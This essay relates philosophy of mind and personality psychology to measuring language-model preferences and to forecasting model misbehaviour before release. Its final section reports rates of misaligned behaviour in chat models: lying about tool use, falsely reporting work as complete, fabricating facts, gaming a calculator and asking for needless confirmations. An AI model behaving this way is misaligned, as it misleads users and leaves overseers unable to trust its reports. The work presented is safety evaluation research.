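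The claim that we cannot manipulate inner states directly depended partly on the available technology, and it does not hold for language models that researchers can steer. Skinner anticipated something like this when he wrote that a technique for changing the second link, the inner state, would increase our control. He added that we would still have to analyse the many cases where people control behaviour through the first link, the external conditions.

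### Fodor's case for the inside

Skinner insisted that psychologists should describe the environment in physical terms rather than guess what a situation "means" to the organism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this demand against him in *Methodological Solipsism* (1980), which starts from the idea that thinking is computation over representations in the head. Computation depends on the form of a representation, roughly its shape, not on whether it is true or what it refers to. Fodor calls this the *formality condition*.

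Fodor's example is a program by Terry Winograd that discussed and moved simulated coloured blocks on request. The programmer had arranged the machine's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real, and the program ran in the same way. Fodor describes it as a computer that "dreams that it's a robot". If minds work like this, psychologists should classify mental states without regard to what exists outside the thinker, a policy he calls *methodological solipsism*, a phrase he borrows from Hilary Putnam. Psychology would then study belief but not knowledge, since nobody can know something false and truth depends on the world.

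Fodor also argues that predicting what people will do depends on knowing how they think of what they want. Suppose John wants to meet the girl next door. If he thinks of her as the girl next door, we can predict that he will call on his neighbour. But "John wants to meet the girl next door" can also be true if John doesn't know she lives there and believes she is in Latvia. We can then predict almost nothing from his relation to her, though it is still just as real. Similarly, Oedipus courts Jocasta because he thinks of her as Jocasta, and he behaves very differently once he thinks of her as his mother, although she is the same woman.

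These cases show that how someone represents a thing affects what he does. They leave open whether his relation to the thing also matters, and Fodor accepts that in principle there could be a "naturalistic" psychology of such relations. He thinks it is hopeless in practice, because its laws would have to describe things in the environment in terms that figure in laws of nature. "What Granny likes with her herring" picks out salt but is useless for stating a law, and "salt" is hardly better. The psychologist needs something like "NaCl", which chemists had to supply. Since people can think about anything, psychologists would have to wait until every other science was finished. There are also no laws about pencils as such, so a behaviourist who says that pencils prompt people to say "pencil" has only restated common knowledge.

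The argument works only if laws about the environment must meet a very high standard, which Fodor does not apply to his own psychology. His prediction that John will go next door holds only "all things being equal". On the interventionist account, a relation need only hold over a useful range of circumstances, and "people who see a pencil and are asked to name it say 'pencil'" does so among English speakers. This would be a dull result, but no duller than the prediction about John.

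### Burge, shadows and cracks

In *Individualism and Psychology*, first published in 1986, the philosopher Tyler Burge instead examined the claims of a successful psychological theory. He argued against *individualism*, the view that a mental state's nature does not depend on its owner's surroundings, so that two physically identical people must be in the same mental states. Putnam had already challenged this view with a story that Fodor retells. On a distant planet, everyone on Earth has an exact double, but the stuff in the rivers there is not H₂O. Putnam claims that when the doubles say "water", they are not talking or thinking about water.

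Burge's main example was David Marr's theory of vision, which explains, among other things, how people see depth with two eyes. Each eye receives a flat image, and the visual system has to match spots in the left image with spots in the right. Many pairings are possible. Marr's solution assumes that a spot belongs to only one place on a surface at any moment, and that depth mostly changes smoothly. Both assumptions are about the physical world, not the brain. The same computation would produce wrong depths in a world where they were false, such as one full of drifting specks.

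Burge then imagines a person in whom thin shadows normally cause a certain visual state. Occasionally a thin crack causes it instead, and the person mistakes the crack for a shadow. In another possible world, the laws of optics are different, there are no such shadows, and cracks normally cause the same physical state. Burge holds that a physical duplicate of the person living there sees the crack correctly, as a crack. If he is right, the two are in different perceptual states even though they are identical inside.

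The philosopher Gabriel Segal proposes instead that both people see something less specific that could be either a crack or a shadow. In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (1991) and *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, Frances Egan argues that Marr's computations are the same in the two worlds, and that theorists bring in the environment when they interpret those computations. According to *Content, Computation and Externalism*, most philosophers agree with her at least that content does not determine which computation a system is performing.

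Burge could lose this argument about classification and still be right about explanation. *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument from Success* treats individualism and methodological solipsism as separate questions to compare. We can name an inner state without mentioning shadows or cracks, but we need to know about the surroundings to say how often it misleads a person. The statement "This computation recovers depth accurately where surfaces are mostly smooth" relates a process that takes place entirely in the head to the world outside it. The duplicates' shared inner state is enough to predict their next eye movements, but to predict whether either will reach for a shadow as though it were a crack, we also need to know which world they are in.

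### The burglar who searches all night

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defends a psychology of knowledge, which Fodor had ruled out. He argues that knowing is a state of mind even though it is a *factive* attitude, meaning that one can know something only if it is true. Part of his case is that knowledge sometimes explains action better than belief does.

A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although every hour increases the risk that someone will catch him. Why did he stay? Williamson's answer is that when he went in, he knew there was a diamond in the house. "He truly believed there was a diamond in the house" is a worse explanation, because a true belief can rest on a mistake. Suppose his only reason for the belief was that someone had told him the diamond was under the bed, when it was really in a drawer. On finding nothing under the bed he would probably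 have given up and left. A burglar who knows there is a diamond is less likely to come across something that changes his mind. In terms of probability, the claim is

P(searches all night | knows) > P(searches all night | believes truly).

P. D. Magnus and Jonathan Cohen reply that explanations in terms of belief do no worse in the cases Williamson considers. The obvious defence is to describe the burglar's beliefs in more detail. One burglar thinks there is a diamond only because he thinks it is under the bed. Another has seen the owner wearing it, has read the insurance papers and has no fixed idea of where she keeps it. From these details we can predict, without mentioning knowledge, that the first man will go home if he finds nothing under the bed and the second will not.

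A blog post, *reply to holmen on williamson* (2009), adds a case in which the burglar has a physical and psychological double who is just as convinced, but whose belief is false because of an extremely improbable quantum event. The double searches in exactly the same way. His conviction seems to explain the search, since he has no knowledge that could explain it.

The richer description answers Williamson's own example, but it doesn't always work. Two burglars might have the same beliefs, evidence and degree of conviction as they climb through the window. In one house the diamond is in a drawer. In the other, the owner sold it that afternoon and left the receipt on her desk. The second burglar finds the receipt at one in the morning and goes home. A fuller description of their beliefs at the window can't explain why they later acted differently, because those beliefs were the same.

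So something outside a burglar's head can improve a prediction made at the start of the night, but it need not be knowledge. "Nothing in the house will change his mind" distinguishes the two burglars and, unlike "he knows there is a diamond", also gives the right prediction for the quantum double. Knowledge is a rough guide to this condition, since people who know something are less likely to run into evidence against it than people who are merely right. It is also useful because we can often tell what someone knows without searching the house.

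Some invented numbers show why the length of the action matters. Let a burglar with a given set of beliefs have a 98% chance of carrying on through each hour if the house contains nothing to discourage him, and an 85% chance if it does. After one hour the difference is 13 percentage points. After eight hours it is

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85 against 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27.

The burglar's inner state at the window predicts the first few minutes about equally well in both houses, but not the whole night. A critic can correctly answer that his beliefs at three in the morning predict what he does then, but someone forecasting at midnight can't yet know what those beliefs will be.

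### Peacocke on what there is to explain

Fodor can also reply that psychology need not explain behaviour under every description. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Darcy, she is also insulting the man she will eventually marry. A theory of her mind should explain why she was rude, but it need not explain why she insulted her future husband. "Searched until dawn a house that really did contain a diamond" might be another description under which psychology need not explain behaviour.

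Christopher Peacocke's "Externalist Explanation" (1993) opposes this restriction. Peacocke holds that states that depend on a person's relations to things explain relational facts about what the person does. Suppose a woman reaches for a cup. Her nerve impulses and muscles explain why her arm went forward and to the left, but not why her hand went *to the cup*. The natural explanation is that she could see where the cup was. This also explains why her hand would have gone to the right if the cup had been there. A description of her actual inner state doesn't cover that case, because she would have been in a different state if the cup had been on her right.

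One can try to explain the relation between hand and cup in two steps, with the cup's position causing a visual state and the visual state causing a movement. Rowland Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, resists treating these steps as more basic than the whole. He thinks that action comes from a causal process that adapts its results to whatever it would in fact be rational to do, and that explanations by external reasons are the fundamental ones.

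For prediction, it doesn't matter much which is more basic, because the two-part version also mentions the cup. But it does matter that one part can hold while the other fails. If the woman wears glasses that shift everything she sees to the left, the same visual state still produces the same movement, but her hand misses the cup. Neither someone who knew only that her hand goes to cups nor someone who knew only how her visual states move her arm could reliably predict whether she will get her coffee.

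Fodor's restriction is easiest to defend for Putnam's doubles, who pour and drink in the same way whatever is in their rivers. Sean Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, agrees that relations of the kind Putnam and Burge describe make no difference to what a mental state can cause, but holds that some other relational properties in psychology do. The woman's relation to the cup seems to be one of these, since moving the cup changes what she does, whereas the chemistry of a distant river changes only what we should say someone is thinking about.

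### Brunswik's samples of situations

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought that psychology's usual method could not show what holds outside the laboratory. An experimenter typically varies one factor, holds the rest constant and tests many people in a few situations chosen for convenience. The experimenter then draws conclusions about both people and situations in general, although only the people were sampled. In *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) proposed also sampling situations from the environment in which people or animals live. An essay from the Brunswik Society (2022) gives the underlying rule that researchers should generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled.

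In one of his studies, Brunswik had someone accompany a student through her ordinary days and stop her at irregular moments to ask how big the thing in front of her was. Her estimates followed the real sizes of objects closely, and much more closely than the sizes of their images on her retina. Laboratory work with arranged illusions would have made her eyesight look worse. Illusions are rare outside the laboratory, and Brunswik wanted a method that would count the occasional failures along with the successes.

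A regularity can also result mostly from the researchers' deliberate choice of tasks. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991) gave people a typical set of general-knowledge questions, which tend to be tricky, and found that people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. When the researchers instead drew German cities at random and asked which of each pair was larger, the overconfidence disappeared. Robin Hogarth argues that neglecting to sample situations has led to notable failures in experimental psychology, and warns economists against repeating them.

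The principle fits in one line. If s is a kind of situation, P(s) the share of life that it makes up and r(s) the rate of the behaviour in it, then the overall rate is

r = Σₛ P(s) · r(s).

A psychologist who picks the situations also picks the weights P(s), usually without noticing. Sampling situations at random from an environment gets the weights right for that environment. In a new environment the weights change, and the method doesn't predict how r will change with them. A random sample can also miss rare situations. If one situation in a thousand produces a disaster, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including no such situation (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

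Representative design is also better suited to prediction than to control, because a psychologist who only samples situations never makes the kind of deliberate change Skinner relied on.

### If–then profiles

Personality psychologists, by contrast, measured the person and paid little attention to the situation. They reasoned that a conscientious person would be more conscientious than others at work, at home and with money. But when Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp in the 1920s, he found that a boy's extraversion in one situation was a poor guide to his extraversion in another. Later studies usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between single behaviours in different situations. Walter Mischel (2009) recalls reading many dissertations in which students blamed their tests for such weak results. He met the same problem when he helped choose the first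 Peace Corps volunteers.

Traits do much better at predicting averages. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at ρ, the correlation between the averages of two separate sets of k occasions is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If single observations correlate at ρ = 0.2, averages of k = 20 observations correlate at 0.83. People's everyday feelings show a similar pattern. Ed Diener and Randy Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, collected reports on 3,512 random occasions from the lives of 42 people. Single responses were rarely very consistent from one situation to another, but average levels tended to be. An employer can therefore use a trait to predict who will be more irritable over a year, even if it is of little use for predicting what someone will do at tomorrow's meeting.

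Mischel and his colleague Yuichi Shoda suspected that the differences in people's behaviour between situations were systematic. In *Intraindividual Stability in the Organization and Patterning of Behavior* (1994), Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright studied 84 children at a six-week residential summer camp for children with behavioural problems. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and noted what the child did, including verbal aggression, whining and giving in, when one of five things happened: another child teased or provoked them, another child approached them in a friendly way, an adult praised them, an adult warned them, or an adult punished them.

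Almost any child is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so a child's raw scores would look stable even if all the children were alike. The researchers therefore measured how far each child departed from what was normal for the group in that situation:

z = (child's rate − average rate of all the children) / spread of the children's rates.

Five such scores make a profile. For each child, the researchers computed one profile from half of the occasions and another from the rest, then correlated the two. Among children who had met each situation often enough, the correlation averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression and 0.19 for the least stable behaviour. One child's figure means little, because two unrelated five-point profiles often correlate at 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. An average of 0.47 over dozens of children is hard to attribute to chance, though it is still a modest correlation. It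 shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.1 to 0.3 for traits, because the trait figures compare people with one another across situations, whereas these compare a child's pattern in one half of the occasions with the same child's pattern in the other.

Some children were consistently more aggressive than the others when an adult warned them but less aggressive when another child was friendly, while other children with a similar average showed the reverse. The first kind of child has an if-then profile in which, *if* an adult gives a warning, *then* the child is more likely to lash out. Suppose that one child is aggressive after 60% of warnings and 10% of friendly approaches, and a second child after 10% and 60%. At a camp where the two situations are equally common, both are aggressive 35% of the time. In a classroom where four out of five of these encounters are warnings, the first child's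 rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50% and the second's is 20%. The profile supplies r(s) in Brunswik's sum and the new setting supplies P(s), so predicting a child's overall rate in that setting requires both programmes.

Shoda, Mischel and Wright described a situation by what it meant to a child, such as being teased or warned, rather than by where it happened, such as woodworking, the dining hall or a cabin meeting. Using places would have been easier, but a child may be praised at woodworking on Monday and teased there on Tuesday, and a profile for woodworking is no help at a school that doesn't have any. Warnings and teasing happen nearly everywhere. Skinner had told psychologists not to describe situations by their meaning, because he worried that such descriptions include the response in the definition of the stimulus. His worry would have been justified if the observers had called something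 a provocation only because the child got angry. But they had fixed the categories in advance and used the same ones for every child, including those who stayed calm when teased. They also didn't need a definition of teasing in physical terms.

The drawback is that anyone using these categories has to assume the children see situations more or less as the observers do. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) makes the child's own interpretation part of the explanation. It proposes that people differ in how easily particular beliefs, expectations, feelings and goals come to mind, and in how these are connected with each other and with features of situations. A child who expects other children to be hostile may hear a friendly greeting as mockery. On this theory, a stable inner organisation produces the stable pattern between situation and behaviour, and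 neither average aggression nor a list of places would reveal that organisation.

The camp study supports the pattern more directly than the mechanism. It tracked the same children in one camp over a few weeks, so it shows that the profiles last but not that they would reappear at home or at school. The researchers also did not test whether changing a child's expectations would change the profile. A teacher who worked out that a child lashes out because of warnings, and not because of the classroom, could try giving fewer warnings without settling what goes on in the child's head, which is roughly what Skinner would have advised.

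## Preferences that change with the writing task

"This model prefers X to Y" describes a behavioural regularity without a condition. Anyone who relies on it assumes that the model will choose X whatever it is doing. Personality psychologists made a similar assumption about traits before they studied if–then profiles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this assumption, arguing that language models have coherent values that persist when a question is reworded. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked models the same kind of question in the middle of a writing task, and many of the answers changed.

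### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated each prompt ten times and swapped the order of the options, because models with no clear preference often pick the same letter every time.

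A *utility* is a number for each outcome, set so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. Since a model's choices vary between runs, Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). If the utilities are independent and normally distributed, the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

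where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Fitting the utilities means finding the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the choices.

No set of utilities can fit a model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, because each utility would have to be higher than the next, all the way round. Such cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models, and the utilities fitted better as models grew. Linear probes could also read the utilities from the activations of larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

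The best-known results are exchange rates between lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. The results implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This calculation magnifies small differences. If a = 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 in b gives an exchange rate of e^2.3, or about ten to one, while a gap of 1.4 gives about four to one.

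Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities were stable by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request and relabelling the options. They also placed the question after long extracts from software engineering work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained strongly correlated across these changes. However, none of the changes made the choice part of another task.

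### The same question inside a piece of writing

Trhlik and colleagues made the choice part of a writing task. At the top of the prompt, they told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and after the two options they told it to make its case in that form. A fifth condition, which they call neutral, had no writing task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before naming its choice, and was told not to declare a tie or refuse. Trhlik and colleagues call these conditions deployment contexts, although they varied only the task, not the tools, users or oversight.

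They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first experiment, each model compared 15 countries on four matters of taste, such as which has "better vibes" or cooler people, and on two questions that were more factual, which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. Each model saw all 105 pairs of countries 20 times in each order, for every question and context. In the second experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues had used. The two experiments produced over 1.2 million choices.

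Five contexts make ten pairs, so five models and six questions give 300 comparisons. The models' choices between countries differed significantly in 111 of them (37%). If context made no difference, about 15 would pass the 5% threshold by chance. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for the factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed significantly most often (33 of 60 comparisons) and the small Llama model's least often (15 of 60).

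The number of places gained or lost shows how far a ranking moved, which statistical significance does not. On matters of taste, Llama-3.3-70B ranked the richer countries of the Global North an average of 2.7 places above those of the Global South in the neutral condition, but only 0.7 places above them in vlog scripts. On the factual questions, the gap was 7.5 places in every context, the largest possible with these countries.

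The writing task also changed how consistently a model chose the same country when the options swapped places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92% of trials in the neutral condition, but only 72% in Reddit posts. These tests exclude trials in which the choice changed with the order, so the Reddit figures leave out many more trials.

Francisco Kerche and colleagues had earlier audited GPT-4o-mini, found that it favoured the Global North, and described this as a built-in feature. Trhlik and colleagues found that Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the Global South on matters of taste, but that all five models moved towards the South between the neutral condition and the vlog script. The statement "models favour the Global North" was therefore false for three of the five, while the relational statement "a vlog script moves the ranking towards the South" was true for all of them.

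To check that context mattered more than wording, Trhlik and colleagues reran the country experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with new wording, such as "composing a reddit post" instead of "writing" one. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words.

| Change made to Llama-3.3-70B | Comparisons with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| Different writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
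| Same task in other words | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Different temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The figure for temperature is what chance alone would produce. The new wording also moved each country by only 0.36 places on average, and the differences between writing tasks reappeared under it. This agrees with what Mazeika and colleagues found about rewording. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because changing a verb is a much smaller edit than changing the task. A stricter control would add an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Mazeika and colleagues did something close to this with software extracts, but on different models.

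### How much of the value system moved

The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.96. Every model still ranked nuclear war and mass extinction near the bottom. Mentioning the context when describing preferences this strong would add almost no information.

Rankings changed more within categories. After a correction for multiple tests, 60.8% of outcomes ranked significantly differently in at least one pair of contexts. World events were the most stable category, while animal welfare, human life and the model's own survival were among the least stable. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above averting one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts.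 A developer who measured these preferences only in the neutral condition would have wrongly predicted the ones in school essays.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates between outcomes changed 2.47-fold across contexts. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context, divided one outcome's utility by another's, and compared the largest of the five resulting ratios with the smallest. The change for the median pair of outcomes ranged from 1.69-fold for the small Llama to 3.68-fold for Claude, and 2.47 is the average over the models.

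This is weaker evidence than the changes in rank. The figure compares the two most extreme of five contexts, and the typical change between two contexts was 1.55-fold. The ratio is also very sensitive when the second outcome is worth little more than "no change". If its utility falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the ratio grows fivefold, even though the model's choices may barely change. Trhlik and colleagues ran their wording and temperature controls only on the country questions, so it is unclear how much rephrasing the prompt would change these ratios. When Qwen had to answer without writing anything first, its median change fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold.

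The utility of saving a life, divided by the utility of receiving a fixed sum such as $1 million, changed 1.89-fold at the median. Trhlik and colleagues describe this as a near doubling of a life's monetary equivalent, but a ratio of utilities is not a price. On the logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, an outcome with twice the utility of $1 million would usually be worth far more than $2 million. To find out how the price changes, researchers would have to offer many different sums in each context and see at which sum the model switches from saving the life to taking the money.

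A smaller experiment by Trhlik and colleagues shows how rankings can exaggerate a change. Nine models wrote 22,500 texts on 100 essay topics, and automatic classifiers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' rankings on these measures changed from one context to the next. Yet the median difference from a reference text on the same topic was only 0.3 percentage points, and no personality trait varied by more than 1.6 points across models and contexts. Because the models were so close together that tiny differences reordered them, Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such rankings are noisy, rather than evidence that the models behave very differently.

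### One disposition or several

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a preference belongs to a model in a context, and that researchers should report the two together. But one could also say that the model has a single disposition that responds to different inputs, just as someone who orders coffee at breakfast and wine at dinner has the same tastes at both meals.

As they stand, these readings do not conflict. Any table that gives a utility for each outcome in each context can be rewritten as one function of outcome and context, and the model's weights are the same throughout. The second reading becomes a real claim only if it predicts choices that nobody has yet measured. One version would be that a model mixes its usual values with those it attributes to the author of the piece:

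μ(x in context c) = (1 − w) · μ(x with no task) + w · μ(x for a typical author in c).

Researchers could estimate the last term by asking the model directly what a typical Reddit poster would choose. They could then find the weight w for Reddit from 25 of the outcomes and use it to predict the other 25. If one weight per context predicted the choices well, a developer would need only a few measurements for each new use of the model. Otherwise, the developer would have to measure the preferences again each time.

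The coherence of the choices doesn't settle the matter. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model that it was a particular politician, with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden", and fitted utilities to its answers. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's and at 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. The same weights can therefore produce very different utilities, depending on whom the model is speaking for. Trhlik and colleagues chose writing tasks because these do not tell the model to be someone else. But a vlog script still puts the model in the position of the person who will read it aloud, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a change in preference from a change in the model's estimate of what the user wants.

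Asking the question after the writing task would help separate these explanations. The model could finish a Reddit post about two countries and only then answer which country it prefers. If its answer went back to the one it gives with no task, it was probably choosing on the author's behalf while it wrote. If the shift persisted, the task would have affected more than the post.

Researchers can also look inside the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which tasks the models' ordinary assistant character preferred. The same probe also predicted the preferences of other characters that the models played, and steering with it changed all of those characters' choices. This is some evidence for a shared inner variable. A similar probe, trained with no writing task and then applied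 inside Reddit posts and school essays, could have three results:

- The reading changes along with the choice. The context then alters the model's evaluation, but the link from evaluation to choice stays the same, which would favour an internal statement.
- The reading stays the same while the choice changes. Something other than this evaluation, perhaps a guess about the reader, then makes the difference.
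- The reading no longer predicts choices at all. The models may then use different representations for different tasks, and preferences would belong to model and context together in a stronger sense.

Training can also help test whether a model's preferences carry across writing tasks. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but these were still bare two-option questions. If the new preferences also appeared in news articles and vlog scripts, the training would have changed something the model uses across tasks.

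*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated preferences with their moves in three social dilemmas, games in which a player can gain at others' expense. Without a persona, the models' answers suggested more concern for other players and the environment than their moves did. But preferences and decision-making habits estimated from moves in one game generally predicted moves in another at least as well as assuming that a model would pursue its assigned priorities almost perfectly. A disposition may therefore persist across games even where a model's stated preferences don't match its moves.

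### What "writing a Reddit post" stands for

Even if the relational statement is right, "when it is writing a Reddit post" may be the wrong condition. Trhlik and colleagues note that a writing task sets the register, audience and point of view all at once. Writing a Reddit post may be just one instance of the real condition, as scarlet was just one shade of the red that the pigeon was trained to respond to.

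Formality alone is unlikely to explain why preferences change with the writing task. The models wrote most formally in school essays and least formally in vlog scripts, yet the average outcome differed by only 1.9 places between those two contexts, less than between any other pair. The largest difference, 3.5 places, was between Reddit and the neutral condition. Llama-3.3-70B's country rankings don't follow formality either. On matters of taste, its gap between North and South was 2.2 places in both school essays and Reddit posts.

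Mentioning the writing task was enough to change Llama-3.3-70B's choices, even before it wrote anything. In a further run, the model had to name a country immediately after reading that it was writing a Reddit post, a vlog script or one of the other pieces. Significant comparisons rose from 22 to 41 of 60. The vlog script task moved the ranking about one place towards the South in this run, compared with two when the model wrote the script first, so writing in that voice may add to the effect.

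To separate the remaining candidates, researchers would need prompts that break up the usual combinations, such as a formal Reddit post, a chatty news article or a vlog script in the third person. Eight prompts would cover every combination of two registers, two audiences and two points of view. Replacing "Reddit" with "an online forum" would show whether the name of the site matters. If every informal forum had the same effect, the statement should mention forums, though it would then also cover untested sites.

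*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) used this approach for purchases and varied one cue at a time. Describing a purchase as a special treat rather than a normal one made models choose the premium option 248% more often. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account made them choose it 36% more often. Models already preferred premium options without any cue, and most of the gap between the two kinds of cue arose because practical cues lowered that preference. Trhlik and colleagues similarly found that their neutral condition was the second most unusual of the five, after Reddit. A question with no task around it is therefore also a context, and preferences measured that way need to be labeled with it, like any others.

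## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

If a model's behaviour changes with the task, a developer who wants to know how it will behave in use has to decide which tasks to test. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tried leaving that decision to its users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that people had had with one model and let its successor write the next reply. They treated the share of bad replies as a forecast of how often the successor would misbehave after release. This is close to Brunswik's representative design, with conversations in place of everyday situations. The forecasts make no use of the models' activations, so they show how much one can predict without mentioning inner states. (This is Marcus Williams's team at OpenAI, not the Williams who argued that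 interpretability needs philosophy.)

### From old conversations to a forecast

Call the new model X and the old one Y. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, which gives a *prefix*, and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix, using software as close as possible to the real product.
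3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and measure its rate.
5. After release, apply the same grading to X's real conversations and compare the rates.

For a category of misbehaviour c, Williams and colleagues write r_c(X → Y) for the rate in the replayed conversations and r_c(X) for the rate after X's release. The arrow runs from the model that writes the replies to the model whose conversations supplied the prefixes. If h stands for a prefix, the two rates are

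r_c(X → Y) = Σₕ P(h | Y is deployed) · P(c | h, X)

r_c(X) = Σₕ P(h | X is deployed) · P(c | h, X).

The second factor is the same in both lines as long as X receives the same input in the replay as it would in the product. Apart from chance, the forecast can then go wrong only if people bring different conversations to X than they brought to Y. Nobody has to work out which features of a conversation lead to misbehaviour, because X replies to each conversation itself. The result is a relational statement with a very broad condition, the whole mix of conversations that ChatGPT's users were having over some period.

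Each replay covers a single reply, so it leaves out how the user would have responded to X. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The grader is another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, with written instructions for each category. For some categories it also reads the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it replies. For example, a reply counts as "fabricated facts" if it presents as true something that the chain of thought indicated was false. The chain of thought, which is text rather than a pattern of activations, helps define the behaviour here but is not part of the condition that predicts it.

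### Four models and twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software first removed identifying details. The researchers excluded business accounts, coding agents, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates apply to ordinary chat.

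Eleven of the twenty categories concern content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are forms of misalignment, such as inventing the output of a tool. One of them, "misrepresenting work completion", is the chat version of the coding agent's false report.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. It then made the replay software more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, not all of which preceded the release.

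Williams and colleagues compared the method with two others that need fewer resources. The first was OpenAI's existing practice of testing new models on hard prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests covered only nine of the content categories. The second method assumes that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model.

### Direction and size of the changes

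Developers often want to know first whether a problem will get better or worse. Among the content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the hard prompts. Across all twenty categories, replaying correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

Three of the hard prompts' six errors came from extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so all three releases tied at zero, and each tie counted as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, replaying predicts nine of ten changes correctly, and the hard prompts predict seven. With the smaller changes included, the counts are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27. Replaying still does better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

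The team made 60 forecasts of the size of the rates, one for each category in each of three releases. The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

A correlation of 0.91 doesn't by itself show that the forecasts predict change, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Anyone who knew which ones were common could get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

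| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

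The team had registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat the old rates, and the data did not support it. To score a forecast p for a category that turned up K times in N replies, they used

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower the more probable the observed count was under the forecast. Replaying scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66).

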